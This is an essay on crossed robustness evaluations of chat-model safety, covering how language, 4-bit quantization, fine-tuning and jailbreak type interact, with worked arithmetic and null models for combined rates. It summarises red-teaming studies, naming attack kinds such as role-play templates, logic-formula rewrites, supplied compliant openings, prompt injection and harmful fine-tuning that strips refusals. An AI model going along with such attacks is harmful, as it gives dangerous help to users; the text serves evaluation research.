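# Crossing robustness factors in AI evaluation: when combinations reveal mechanisms and when they only multiply benchmarks

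## What it means to cross robustness factors

A crossed evaluation tests an AI model under combinations of conditions that researchers already know affect it individually. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and they check those refusals mostly in English and often on the original, uncompressed model. But users also write in Bengali, run a compressed copy on a laptop, retrain the model on their company's documents, or phrase a request to trick the model. Each of these conditions is a robustness factor, meaning that it is known to change how well a model performs or how safely it behaves. A crossed evaluation might, for example, send the compressed copy a trick prompt in Bengali.

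### Four common factors, taken singly

Language matters because safety training leans heavily on English. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models with harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into four African languages. Every model gave the fewest harmful answers in English, but translation alone added little. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili, and the higher rate represents about eight answers to 47 prompts. GPT-4, an older model, did far worse. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, cites a 79% attack success rate against it for prompts translated into languages with little training data.

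Compression usually means quantization, which stores a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits by rounding each to the nearest allowed value. At 4 bits there are sixteen allowed values, and the copy takes up about a quarter of the original's space. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that quantization can make a model refuse more or less often. A small Llama model refused more at 4 bits, complying with 34.8% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), down from 45.0% at full precision. A small Qwen model refused less. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

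Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Benign fine-tuning uses only harmless data, but it can still weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, across 138 fine-tuned models, a simple readout of the internal activations still identifies harmful requests after refusals have weakened.

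Attack type is the kind of trick used in the prompt. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and template attacks, along with attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, had the highest average success rates. For requests about sexual content, however, the share of unsafe answers was lower with an attack (17.67%) than without one (20.31%).

### The outcome and the judge

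Studies of this kind mostly report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a judge. The judge is the person, classifier or language model that labels each answer safe or unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the formula, here in slightly simplified notation for a set H of harmful requests:

ASR = (1/|H|) × Σ 1[judge labels the answer to x unsafe], summed over every request x in H

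The bracketed term equals 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise, so 30 unsafe answers to 200 requests make a rate of 15%.

The choice of judge can change that figure more than most robustness factors do. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three scoring procedures to the same eight attacks on the same three models, and the average success rate was 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8%, depending on the procedure. In the supplied-opening test, Kaya's language-model judge rated 21.1% of the Qwen model's replies harmful, while human labelers rated 38.3% harmful. Two rates are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced both under the same rules.

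### A worked example with invented numbers

A factor's levels are its possible settings. For example, Korean is a level of the language factor, and 4-bit precision is a level of the compression factor. A cell is one combination of levels, such as a 4-bit model prompted in Korean. The smallest crossed evaluation has two factors with two levels each, which makes four cells. The attack success rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

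| Invented rates | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 10% |
| Second language | 15% | 25% |

English at full precision is the baseline. A simple effect is the change that one factor makes while the other stays at a fixed level, and a 2×2 table holds four of them:

- switching language at full precision: 15 − 5 = 10 points
- switching language at 4 bits: 25 − 10 = 15 points
- quantizing, with English prompts: 10 − 5 = 5 points
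- quantizing, with prompts in the second language: 25 − 15 = 10 points

The main effect of a factor is the average of its simple effects. Here, the main effect is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.5 points for language and (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 points for quantization.

The interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes when the other factor changes. Switching language costs 10 points at full precision and 15 at 4 bits, so the interaction is 15 − 10 = 5 points. Starting from quantization gives the same answer, 10 − 5 = 5. Written out in full, the difference between the two differences is

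25 − 15 − 10 + 5 = 5 points.

We can also get the same figure by adding the two separate effects to the baseline. This predicts 5 + 10 + 5 = 20% for the combined cell, but the invented model's result was 25%. The extra five points are the interaction on a percentage-point scale, though the answer can differ on a ratio scale.

Interactions can also be negative. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, works through a field trial on peas in which nitrogen fertilizer raised the total yield by 47.8 units without potash and by only 19.6 with it, a difference of −28.2. Yates then halves this difference, as some statisticians still do, so anyone comparing interactions across papers should check whether each paper applies the factor of one half.

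A large interaction can make a main effect nearly worthless as a description. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested ten languages with and without jailbreaks. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe answers to 6% of plain requests in English and 54% in Bengali, so Bengali looks much the more dangerous language. With an attack that rewrites the request as a formula in logic, the rates were 74% in English and 30.5% in Bengali. Averaged over those two conditions, moving from English to Bengali raises the rate by about 2 points, although the actual changes were +48 and −43.5. (Some of the fall in Bengali may be confusion on the model's part, since answers that the judge labelled invalid did not count as unsafe.)

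Main effects also depend on which levels a researcher includes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, adding the unattacked requests lowered the average from 68.3% to 62.1%, although the models and attacks stayed the same.

### Why one factor at a time cannot show an interaction

A smaller experiment would skip the fourth cell and measure only the baseline, the language change alone, and quantization alone. In the invented example, it would correctly find rates of 5%, 15% and 10%. But calculating the interaction requires all four rates. If the fourth were 12%, the interaction would be −8 points. At 20% it would be zero, and at 60% it would be 40 points. Running more prompts in the three measured cells would make their rates more precise but would not narrow the range for the fourth.

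The argument against varying one factor at a time is a century old and comes from agricultural research. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) rejects the maxim that an experimenter should ask nature one question at a time, because "if we ask her a single question, she will often refuse to answer". Fisher's alternative became known as the factorial experiment, which *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937) defines as one that includes all combinations of several sets of treatments. A fully crossed evaluation applies this design to a language model.

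In *Complex Experiments*, Yates imagines a dispute between two specialists. One tests fertilizers on a single crop variety, and the other tests varieties at a single dose of fertilizer. When the second announces a better variety, the first specialist's results apply to a variety that nobody will grow any more. The first can reply that the variety trials used a dose that nobody will recommend. The same problem arises in AI evaluation when one team measures quantization only in English and another compares languages only on the full-precision model. Neither team can say what a 4-bit model does in Korean without assuming that the effects of quantization and language add.

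Sometimes that assumption is wrong. *Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) describes an experiment at SKF, a ball-bearing manufacturer, in which engineers varied the heat treatment of the inner ring, the shape of the outer ring and the design of the cage that holds the balls. The cage made little difference, but changing the two ring factors together increased the bearing's life fivefold. Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades before anyone discovered this, likely, Box suggests, because most engineers had changed only one factor at a time.

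Crossing has a second advantage, even when the experiment finds no interaction. The experimenter uses every measurement twice, because each of the four cells helps estimate the main effects of both language and quantization.

### How the cells multiply

The drawback of crossing factors is the number of cells, which is the product of the number of levels in each factor. Nine languages, four precisions and five attacks make 9 × 4 × 5 = 180 cells for each model, while changing one factor at a time from a common baseline would take 1 + 8 + 3 + 4 = 16. At 200 requests per cell, that is 36,000 answers to generate and judge instead of 3,200. Adding a factor with two levels would double the 36,000.

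A grid of 180 cells supports 179 independent comparisons. Main effects account for 15 of them (eight for language, three for precision and four for attack), and interactions between two factors account for 68. The other 96, more than half, belong to the three-way interaction, which is how much the interaction between language and precision, for example, changes from one attack to the next. Few people could say in advance what such a pattern should look like or what they would conclude from it. A fractional factorial design can reduce the number of evaluations by running only a balanced selection of the cells, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

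Published grids reach this size. Atil and colleagues crossed ten languages with three prompt conditions on six models, which gives 180 rates for each of two sets of harmful requests. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) crosses ten content categories, six styles of persuasion and four Indian languages. Its 7,200 prompts cover 240 combinations, or thirty prompts per combination if they are evenly spread. With thirty prompts, one answer changes a combination's rate by 3.3 percentage points, which is most of the interaction in the invented table.

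### What a combined result is good for

Anyone planning or reading a crossed evaluation has to ask what the combined results add to the separate ones. The combined results may help explain how a model works, reveal a risk that matters for deployment, or do neither.

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) compressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common quantization method, and sent it harmful requests in several languages. The results for the original and quantized models in English and Arabic form a 2×2 table. Quantization lowered the share of safe answers from 83.3% to 78.7% in English and from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. The drop was about 12 points larger in Arabic, and this difference is the interaction between quantization and language.

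A company about to offer that compressed model to Arabic speakers should stop. It would have the same reason to stop if the separate effects had predicted exactly 15.3%, because the rate that matters is the one for the combination it plans to use.

The table is much weaker as an explanation. It fits the idea that refusals in Arabic depend on finer differences between weights, which rounding destroys first. But the same compressed model also dropped from 76.5% to 34.7% on an English multiple-choice safety test, so compression may simply have damaged the model generally. The study also counts nonsensical answers separately from safe ones, so some of the lost safe answers may have become gibberish rather than help with a crime. Deciding between these explanations would require further measurements of what happens inside the model or what the non-safe answers contain.

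Many cells serve neither purpose. Suppose the fourth cell in the invented table were 20%, for a language that nobody using the 4-bit copy speaks. The result would match the sum of the separate effects, so there would be no interaction to explain and no user to warn. A grid of 180 cells can contain many such cells, and each takes as much compute to run as a useful one.

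## Why so many crossed evaluations are published

Many crossed evaluations begin with the argument that some papers have studied factor A and others factor B, but none has studied the two together, so a new study should fill the gap. Researchers can make this argument for almost any pair of factors, which helps explain why such studies keep appearing and why the argument is weak.

### A study built on an empty cell

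Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025) follow the pattern closely in *AQUA-LLM*. They want small language models to answer cybersecurity questions on cheap hardware, such as a power-grid device that interprets intrusion alerts, so the models must be compressed. They cite papers in which quantization reduced accuracy and robustness, others in which fine-tuning restored a quantized model's accuracy, and others in which fine-tuning made full-precision models harder to attack. They write that the remaining combination, the effect of fine-tuning on the robustness of quantized models, "remains underexplored".

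Earlier work had already studied this combination. In their review of related work, Gungor and colleagues credit Kumar and colleagues with showing that fine-tuning and quantization together can make a model easier to attack. In the next paragraph, they still call the combination "insufficiently explored".

The experiment itself is a 2×2 design, repeated on six small open models. Each model appears in its original form, quantized to 4 bits, fine-tuned, and both quantized and fine-tuned. The training data were multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, 850 from a benchmark called CyberMetric and 116 from another called CyberBench. To measure robustness, the team used prompt injection, an attack that slips malicious instructions into a model's input, and aimed it at cybercrimes such as phishing. GPT-3.5 wrote 50 or 100 attack prompts per configuration, and GPT-3.5 also judged the answers. These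 are the average attack success rates, with CyberMetric as the training data:

| Average over six models | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 52.25% | 77.92% |
| Fine-tuned | 76.25% | 71.58% |

Quantization raised the rate by 25.67 points in models without fine-tuning and lowered it by 4.67 points in fine-tuned models, an interaction of −30.34 points. Because the effect of quantization changes direction, this is a crossover interaction. If the result holds up, it is surprising and deserves an explanation.

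Gungor and colleagues suggest that quantization may act as regularization, a constraint that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They did not test this, though a test would have been simple. If regularization protects the model, another form of it should also lower the attack rate at full precision. They could have tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which they had set to zero.

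The average also hides two very different groups of models. In the model-by-model results, quantization took the Llama model from 5% to 80% and the Qwen model from 5% to 76%, while the other four rose by between 9 and 18 points. Two models account for nearly three quarters of the total increase. When Al Hakim and colleagues compressed another 8-billion-parameter Llama to 4 bits, its share of safe answers in English fell by less than five points. The two studies used different methods and prompts, but researchers should read the actual answers before trying to explain a 75-point jump.

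The order of operations also matters. In the combined configuration, the team compressed each model first and then trained a small set of extra weights on top of it. A company that fine-tunes a model and then compresses it would produce a different model, which the table does not cover.

Combining the two steps raised accuracy on CyberMetric from 70.42% for the original models to 98.25%. But attacks succeeded 71.58% of the time against the combined models, compared with 52.25% against the original ones. The abstract's claim that the combination "enhances both LLM robustness and predictive performance" is therefore true of robustness only in comparison with models that had undergone one of the two steps.

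### How one filled cell opens others

Research on languages shows how the same argument can be reused. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) observe that many papers have examined quantization in English but "none have evaluated across languages". In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) make the equivalent point about fine-tuning attacks, in which someone removes a model's refusals by training it on a few harmful examples. They write that existing studies "focus solely on English", and they claim to be the first to identify that such an attack in one language carries over to others.

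By changing the training data or the outcome measured, researchers can publish a new study of two factors that others have already crossed. Poppi and colleagues had used harmful training data, which left benign data in several languages to be tested. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, present "the first comprehensive empirical study" of that combination and say that it "fills this gap". Similarly, Marchisio and colleagues had measured general performance, such as translation and mathematics, and Al Hakim and colleagues later crossed the same two factors to measure safety.

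Literature reviews can also claim to be first by adding qualifiers that each exclude a competing review. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* discusses earlier reviews of multilingual safety, then introduces itself as the first systematic review, under a formal protocol, devoted exclusively to African and low-resource languages.

Untested combinations of factors accumulate faster than anyone can test them. Ten robustness factors form 45 pairs and 120 triples. An eleventh adds ten more pairs and 45 more triples, before anyone has chosen the levels, the models or the outcome.

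### Why an empty cell is weak evidence

There are so many possible combinations that most would be unstudied whether or not they were interesting. The absence of a study is therefore weak evidence about the value of running one, and it may even count slightly against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 factors form 190 pairs, ten of which interact informatively, and that researchers have tested 40 pairs. If they picked the 40 at random, about eight of the remaining 150 pairs, or 5%, should be informative. If they picked with some skill and have already found seven of the ten, only three of the 150, or 2%, are informative.

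The argument is stronger where neglect has an obvious cause other than good judgement, and language is the best example. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models and found that 113 of them (78.5%) were only in English. The datasets reflect who made them and which languages those people had available, not a conclusion that a language such as Bengali would be uninformative.

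Even so, an open question needs a reason to expect one result and a reason to doubt it, not just an untested combination. Earlier work had found that compression disproportionately damages rare features of the training data, which suggested to Marchisio and colleagues that less common languages would suffer most. They also had a practical motive, since places with underserved languages often lack computing power and their users are likely to depend on compressed models. Poppi and colleagues went on to propose that a model's languages share the weights responsible for safety, and they looked for those weights. Hawkins and colleagues cite this proposal, which motivates their study better than the gap does, because if the weights are shared, the damage should be broadly similar whatever language the training data are in.

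*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and bases its case on a fault in existing measurements. It argues that multilingual benchmarks score only whether a model refuses, so they miss a model that goes along with a dangerous premise, and that in poorly supported languages they can confuse unsafe answers with ungrammatical ones. Readers can check whether this objection is correct, and an experiment that fixed the fault would improve on earlier ones even if they had already tested some of the same combinations.

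### What makes the format attractive

Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about why they run these studies, but one practical advantage is that most of the parts already exist. Hawkins and colleagues started from a public set of harmless instructions, then had a Gemini model write 1,000 new examples in the same style and translate them into eight languages. For harmful requests, they translated an existing benchmark of 440 prompts and scored the answers with that benchmark's automated judge. They fine-tuned six models in nine languages, with three random seeds and two training lengths, which produced 324 fine-tuned models. The six originals and 27 extra runs to check the training settings brought the total to 357. The team also released its translated training data and prompts, which makes the next study easier to run.

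Another advantage of a crossed evaluation is that it always produces results to report. A researcher who looks for a mechanism inside a model may find nothing after months of work, but one who runs all four combinations of quantization and fine-tuning will have four numbers, and any pattern among them can support a paper. If the two factors together do worse than expected, the researcher can report that they compound each other. If they do better, the researcher can report that one protects against the other, and if the results vary between models, that the effect is heterogeneous. Only a result that exactly matches the prediction is hard to publish, and even that can be presented as evidence of robustness.

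Novel combinations may also attract citations. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) analysed 17.9 million papers by the pairs of journals each cited. Papers that cited mostly conventional pairs but included a few unusual ones were about twice as likely to become highly cited. This gives little support to crossing robustness factors, because a paper on quantization and language cites neighbouring conferences on language processing and machine learning, and would probably look quite conventional by this measure.

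Available counts point to fast growth in the datasets from which crossed evaluations can be built. Röttger and colleagues found nine safety datasets from 2020 or earlier, 16 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024. The share that took some or all of their content from older datasets rose from 23.3% in 2023 to 57.6% in 2024. Röttger and colleagues read this as a sign of maturity. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but it also makes new combinations easy to produce. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a 2025 review in which Yong and colleagues covered nearly 300 publications and found a widening gap between research on English and research on other languages.

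No one seems to have counted how many crossed evaluations are published. The growth in datasets is consistent with researchers crossing factors more often, but it does not measure how often they do so.

Researchers also produce more safety datasets than developers report using. Röttger and colleagues checked the release documents of 29 leading models and found results on only 14 open safety datasets, six of which appeared only once. The five most popular dated from 2020 to 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets in the review were newer. Researchers who justify another grid as a service to developers should ask which developers would consult it.

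### A parallel from health research

Health research offers a quantified example of what can happen when good data, standard code and a long list of variables are available together. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from thousands of Americans, and anyone can download the data. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group could build a matrix of NHANES variables and correlate them in search of significant results, without any hypothesis.

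In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that linked a single predictor to a single health condition in this survey. They found 341. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024.

Twenty-eight of the papers concerned depression, and each reported a statistically significant link between it and a single predictor, such as vitamin C intake or blood cadmium. Each team had tested its link separately. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one search, and 13 links remained significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. They also found papers that used only some of the available survey years without saying why. Ten of 14 papers about one marker of inflammation had left out available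 data.

In a follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that repeated the same pairing of exposure and outcome. They found 411, covering 156 pairings. The yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same dietary score to chronic kidney disease.

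Crossed evaluations carry the same risk of false discoveries. The 180-cell grid described earlier contains 68 comparisons for interactions between two factors. If no real interaction existed and a researcher tested each comparison at the usual 5% level, three or four would still look significant on average. A paper that reports only the most striking cells would hide this, much as 28 separate papers on depression did.

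The comparison with the NHANES papers fails in other respects. Suchak and colleagues object to those papers partly because they examine one factor at a time and miss interactions, which crossed evaluations measure. The survey only observes people, so a link between vitamin D and depression may come from poverty or poor diet. In an evaluation, the researcher sets the precision and the language, so a difference between cells has far fewer possible causes. Many NHANES papers also covered combinations that had already been studied, whereas researchers who run crossed evaluations at least aim for untested ones. Suchak and colleagues also suspect that paper mills, which sell manuscripts to academics, produced part of the surge, and nothing comparable has come to light about crossed evaluations.

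### Running has become cheaper than checking

AI tools further reduce the work of running a grid. A model can translate the prompts, write the code that runs every cell, score the answers and draft the paper. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift toward safer questions.

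Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For 44% of the scientists, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Survey participants came from online panels, which may have favoured frequent AI users, and most of the authors work for Google, which sells AI tools.

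How scientists choose questions is changing too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate. They followed up on its output, for example to request a correction or clarification, after only about a third of requests, though they may have checked other replies without writing back.

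Neither study isolates AI evaluation, so any effect on crossed studies has to be inferred. Crossed studies run in software, with no laboratory stage to slow them down. Checking whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean is still slow. Hawkins and colleagues ran more than 2,000 evaluations and had native speakers review the translated prompts, but they relied on machine translation back into English and an automated judge to assess the models' answers. Marchisio and colleagues paid for human ratings, and in Japanese the raters found a 16.0% drop in quality where the automatic tests had found 1.7%. A team can add a tenth language to a grid in an afternoon, but it takes longer to find people who can read several hundred answers in that language, so a team in a hurry will skip that step.

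### Would a larger map help?

Psychologists had a version of this argument half a century ago. Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, wrote *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) as a commentary on a set of experimental papers at a symposium. It lists 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions that they used to explain them, such as whether the mind searches memory serially or in parallel. Every new phenomenon prompted many experiments, and "the combinational variations flow from our experimental laboratories". One effect in listening had led to hundreds of papers over 18 years without a settled explanation. Newell admired the individual symposium papers, but he could not convince himself that another 300 excellent papers would add up to a science.

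Part of his diagnosis applies well to language models. People can do the same task by different methods, so an experimenter has to find out which method each person is using and "never average over methods". The AQUA-LLM average breaks this rule if two of the six models nearly always refused before compression and the other four did not. An average over English and Bengali also breaks it when an attack makes a model much less safe in one language and safer in the other, as Atil and colleagues found.

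Newell's remedies were meant to make researchers combine their results. The last, described in Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), was to build a single program able to perform all mental tasks. Newell worked on one until his death in 1992. A theory in that form has to account for the results of every experiment at once.

In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) agree with the complaint but propose a different solution. They blame "one-at-a-time" experiments, which test one or a few hypotheses while holding everything else at values that the theory does not mention. When two teams fix those values differently, nobody can tell whether their results conflict. After a century of research on whether groups outperform individuals working separately, some studies find that they do and others find that they don't,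 and researchers cannot tell from the literature which conditions make the difference.

Their alternative is integrative experiment design, in which researchers first list every dimension along which experiments on a question could differ, including the task, the incentives, the time limit and the participants. Each possible experiment is then a point in this design space. Researchers sample points from across the space, form theories about the results and test those theories on newly sampled points.

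A crossed evaluation can look like a small version of this, but Almaatouq and colleagues warn that more or larger experiments will not solve the problem by themselves. A grid of 180 cells still uses only one judge, one translation system and one quantization method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* showed that changing the scoring procedure alone can transform the results.

The proposal drew several dozen commentaries, many of them critical. Some critics argued that nobody can list the relevant dimensions objectively, because any list depends on a theory about what matters, and that a large study built on a bad list could make results harder to compare. Others feared that researchers would sample one experimental set-up thoroughly when they should still be looking for a better one. Some regarded conflicting results as a normal stage of science, which experimenters get through by refining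 their instruments and removing disturbances.

Almaatouq and colleagues answer the worry about objectivity by arguing that one-at-a-time experiments also come from a design space, but an unacknowledged one. Someone chose the group size and the time limit, often without recording why. This is a good reply because a written list of dimensions gives other people something to dispute, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. In AI evaluation, new attacks and compression methods add dimensions every few months.

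*Representative Design* rejects the claim that one-at-a-time experiments had no realistic alternative. Some seventy years earlier, the psychologist Egon Brunswik had proposed an alternative, which was to sample situations as they occur in the world where the results should apply. For language models, this would mean sampling combinations of prompts, languages and compression settings in proportion to how often users combine them. Few teams could do this with public data at present, since Röttger and colleagues found very few safety datasets that contain natural conversations with users. Such sampling would suit a company that wants to know how often its product fails, but it would be a poor way to study a rare attack, which might not appear in the sample at all.

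Systematic sampling is better suited to explanation, provided that the team commits to predictions first. A team with a 180-cell grid could set aside 40 cells before looking at them, predict their rates from the other 140, and publish the errors. Predictions that are more accurate than a simple sum of the separate effects would be evidence that the team had learned something about how the factors combine.

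## Predicting the combined result from the separate ones

Anyone planning a crossed evaluation should first write down the result they would expect in the combined cell if the factors did not interact. This prediction comes from a null model, a rule that combines the separate results assuming neither factor changes the other's effect. The invented table used the simplest such rule, which adds the two effects to the baseline. Other rules are equally easy to defend and give different predictions from the same three rates.

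### Five null models

In the invented table, the model gave harmful answers to 5% of requests at baseline, 15% in the second language and 10% after quantization. In the formulas below, p is the baseline rate, and a and b are the rates with each factor alone.

| Null model | Combined rate if there is no interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | a + b − p | 20% |
| Independent action | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)/(1 − p) | 19.5% |
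| Stronger factor alone | the larger of a and b | 15% |
| Multiplicative | a × b/p | 30% |
| Additive in log-odds | odds(a) × odds(b)/odds(p), turned back into a rate | 27.1% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rate of 5% means odds of 5/95. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, which is why the last rule has that name. Here the combined odds are (15/85) × (10/90) ÷ (5/95) = 0.373, which corresponds to a rate of 0.373/1.373 = 27.1%.

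The combined cell showed 25%. This is worse than predicted under the additive, independent-action and stronger-factor rules (synergy), but milder than predicted under the multiplicative and log-odds rules (antagonism). Two papers could report the same four rates and draw opposite conclusions, one that quantization and language compound each other and the other that they partly cancel out.

### What each rule assumes

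The choice between the additive, independent-action and stronger-factor rules depends on how much the two factors' effects overlap. For example, a model might answer five of 100 harmful requests at baseline, ten more after translation and five more after quantization, with neither factor making it refuse a request it used to answer. All three rules imply that the combined factors add only answers that one factor would add alone. If the ten and the five don't overlap, the additive rule applies and the total is 5 + 10 + 5 = 20. If the two groups are unrelated, the independent-action rule applies. About half a request is then expected to be in both groups by chance, so the total is about 19.5. If all five are among the ten, the stronger-factor rule applies and the total is 15, because quantization adds nothing to translation.

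Ecologists face the same choice when they predict how many animals will die from two stressors at once. Simple addition assumes that animals sensitive to one stressor tend to be insensitive to the other. In *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, Dey and Koops (2021) say they know of no research that supports this assumption. It also seems doubtful for harmful requests, because if the model only just refuses a request in English, either translation or quantization may be enough to make it comply.

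The multiplicative rule suits safeguards in series. Suppose a filter screens each request before the model receives it, so a harmful answer requires both to fail. Translation makes the filter three times as likely to miss a harmful request, and quantization makes the model twice as likely to answer one that gets through. If each factor affects only its own safeguard, a baseline rate of 5% rises to 5% × 3 × 2 = 30% when the two are combined.

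The log-odds rule suits a single safeguard with a threshold. Suppose each request has a score for how close the model is to answering it, and the model answers whenever the score passes a fixed level. Suppose also that translation and quantization each add a fixed amount to every score. Few requests score just below the threshold at baseline, so with a small shift from quantization the model answers only a few more. Translation moves more requests close to the threshold, so the same shift then has a larger effect. If the scores follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the two shifts add up exactly in log-odds.

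The names of these rules can mislead. *Hypothesis-Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* (Pimentel, Albini and colleagues, 2025) shows that a multiplicative rule gives different predictions when applied to survival and to death. The same is true of refusals and harmful answers. In the invented table, multiplying the refusal rates gives 85 × 90/95 = 80.5%, or 19.5% harmful answers, which is the independent-action prediction. Multiplying the harmful rates instead gives 30%. Ecologists often use "multiplicative" for the survival version, and *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* treats the term as another name for independent action. A paper should therefore give its formula and state which outcome the formula uses.

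### The rules applied to published results

Two of the studies described earlier report all four rates needed for a comparison: Al Hakim and colleagues on Arabic and quantization, and Gungor and colleagues on fine-tuning and quantization. For Al Hakim and colleagues, the figures below are the share of answers that were not safe, including nonsensical ones.

| Prediction for the combined cell | Al Hakim and colleagues | Gungor and colleagues |
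|---|---|---|
| Additive | 72.7% | 101.9% |
| Independent action | 69.9% | 89.0% |
| Stronger factor alone | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Multiplicative | 86.9% | 113.7% |
| Additive in log-odds | 74.2% | 91.2% |
| Observed | 84.7% | 71.6% |

The quantized model did worse in Arabic than four of the five rules predict. Only the multiplicative rule predicts a higher failure rate than the one observed, and it is hard to defend here because the model already failed on 68.1% of Arabic requests before quantization. Increasing that rate by half would take it past 100%. The evidence for synergy is therefore fairly robust to the choice of rule, although it does not identify the cause.

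For the fine-tuned and quantized models, the additive and multiplicative rules both predict impossible rates, above 100%. Falling short of a prediction such as 101.9% is not evidence of antagonism, because any result would fall short of it. But the observed average of 71.6% is also below the predictions of the other three rules, and even below the rate for either factor alone, so it shows antagonism whichever rule is used.

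### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Null models can predict different combined results because they use different scales. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h both add 10 km/h, but the first change saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. Both descriptions are correct, but there is an interaction only when the change is measured in time.

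Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why this matters for psychology. Suppose people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and their share of correct answers falls further in one condition. This doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there, because the share of correct answers is only an indirect measure of how much information remains in memory, and the curve that connects the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves, all of which rise as memory improves. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it. The simpler conclusions, that one condition gives better memory and that memory fades with time, held under all four.

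An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale eliminates it. Suppose the four rates are 1% at baseline, 4% with either factor alone and 16% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 16 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 9. The base-2 logarithms of these percentages are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so on the log scale the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. Each factor adds two units on this scale, whether or not the other is present.

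The interaction in the invented table is removable too. If the scores in the threshold account follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the prediction for the combined cell is 25.0%, which matches the invented model's result, so there is no interaction. Under the logistic distribution, the same result counts as a small antagonism. The two curves are so similar that few researchers could say which one fits their model.

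*The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) works through a similar case with a baseline of 60% and separate rates of 80% and 30%. With no interaction, the combined rate should be 50% under the additive rule, 40% under the multiplicative rule, 53.3% if the effects add on the log-odds scale, and 52.5% if they add on the normal-curve scale. A larger sample cannot settle which prediction is right, because with enough data, a result that fits one of these rules exactly would count as a statistically significant interaction under the others.

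A crossover interaction remains under every such change of scale. Suppose the fourth cell of the invented table were 12%. Quantization would then raise the rate from 5% to 10% in English and lower it from 15% to 12% in the second language. On any scale that keeps the rates in order, the rate would still rise in English and fall in the second language. Finding a crossover can require checking the effects of both factors. Someone who checked only the effect of language would miss this one, because changing language raises the rate at both precisions (from 5% to 15% and from 10% to 12%).

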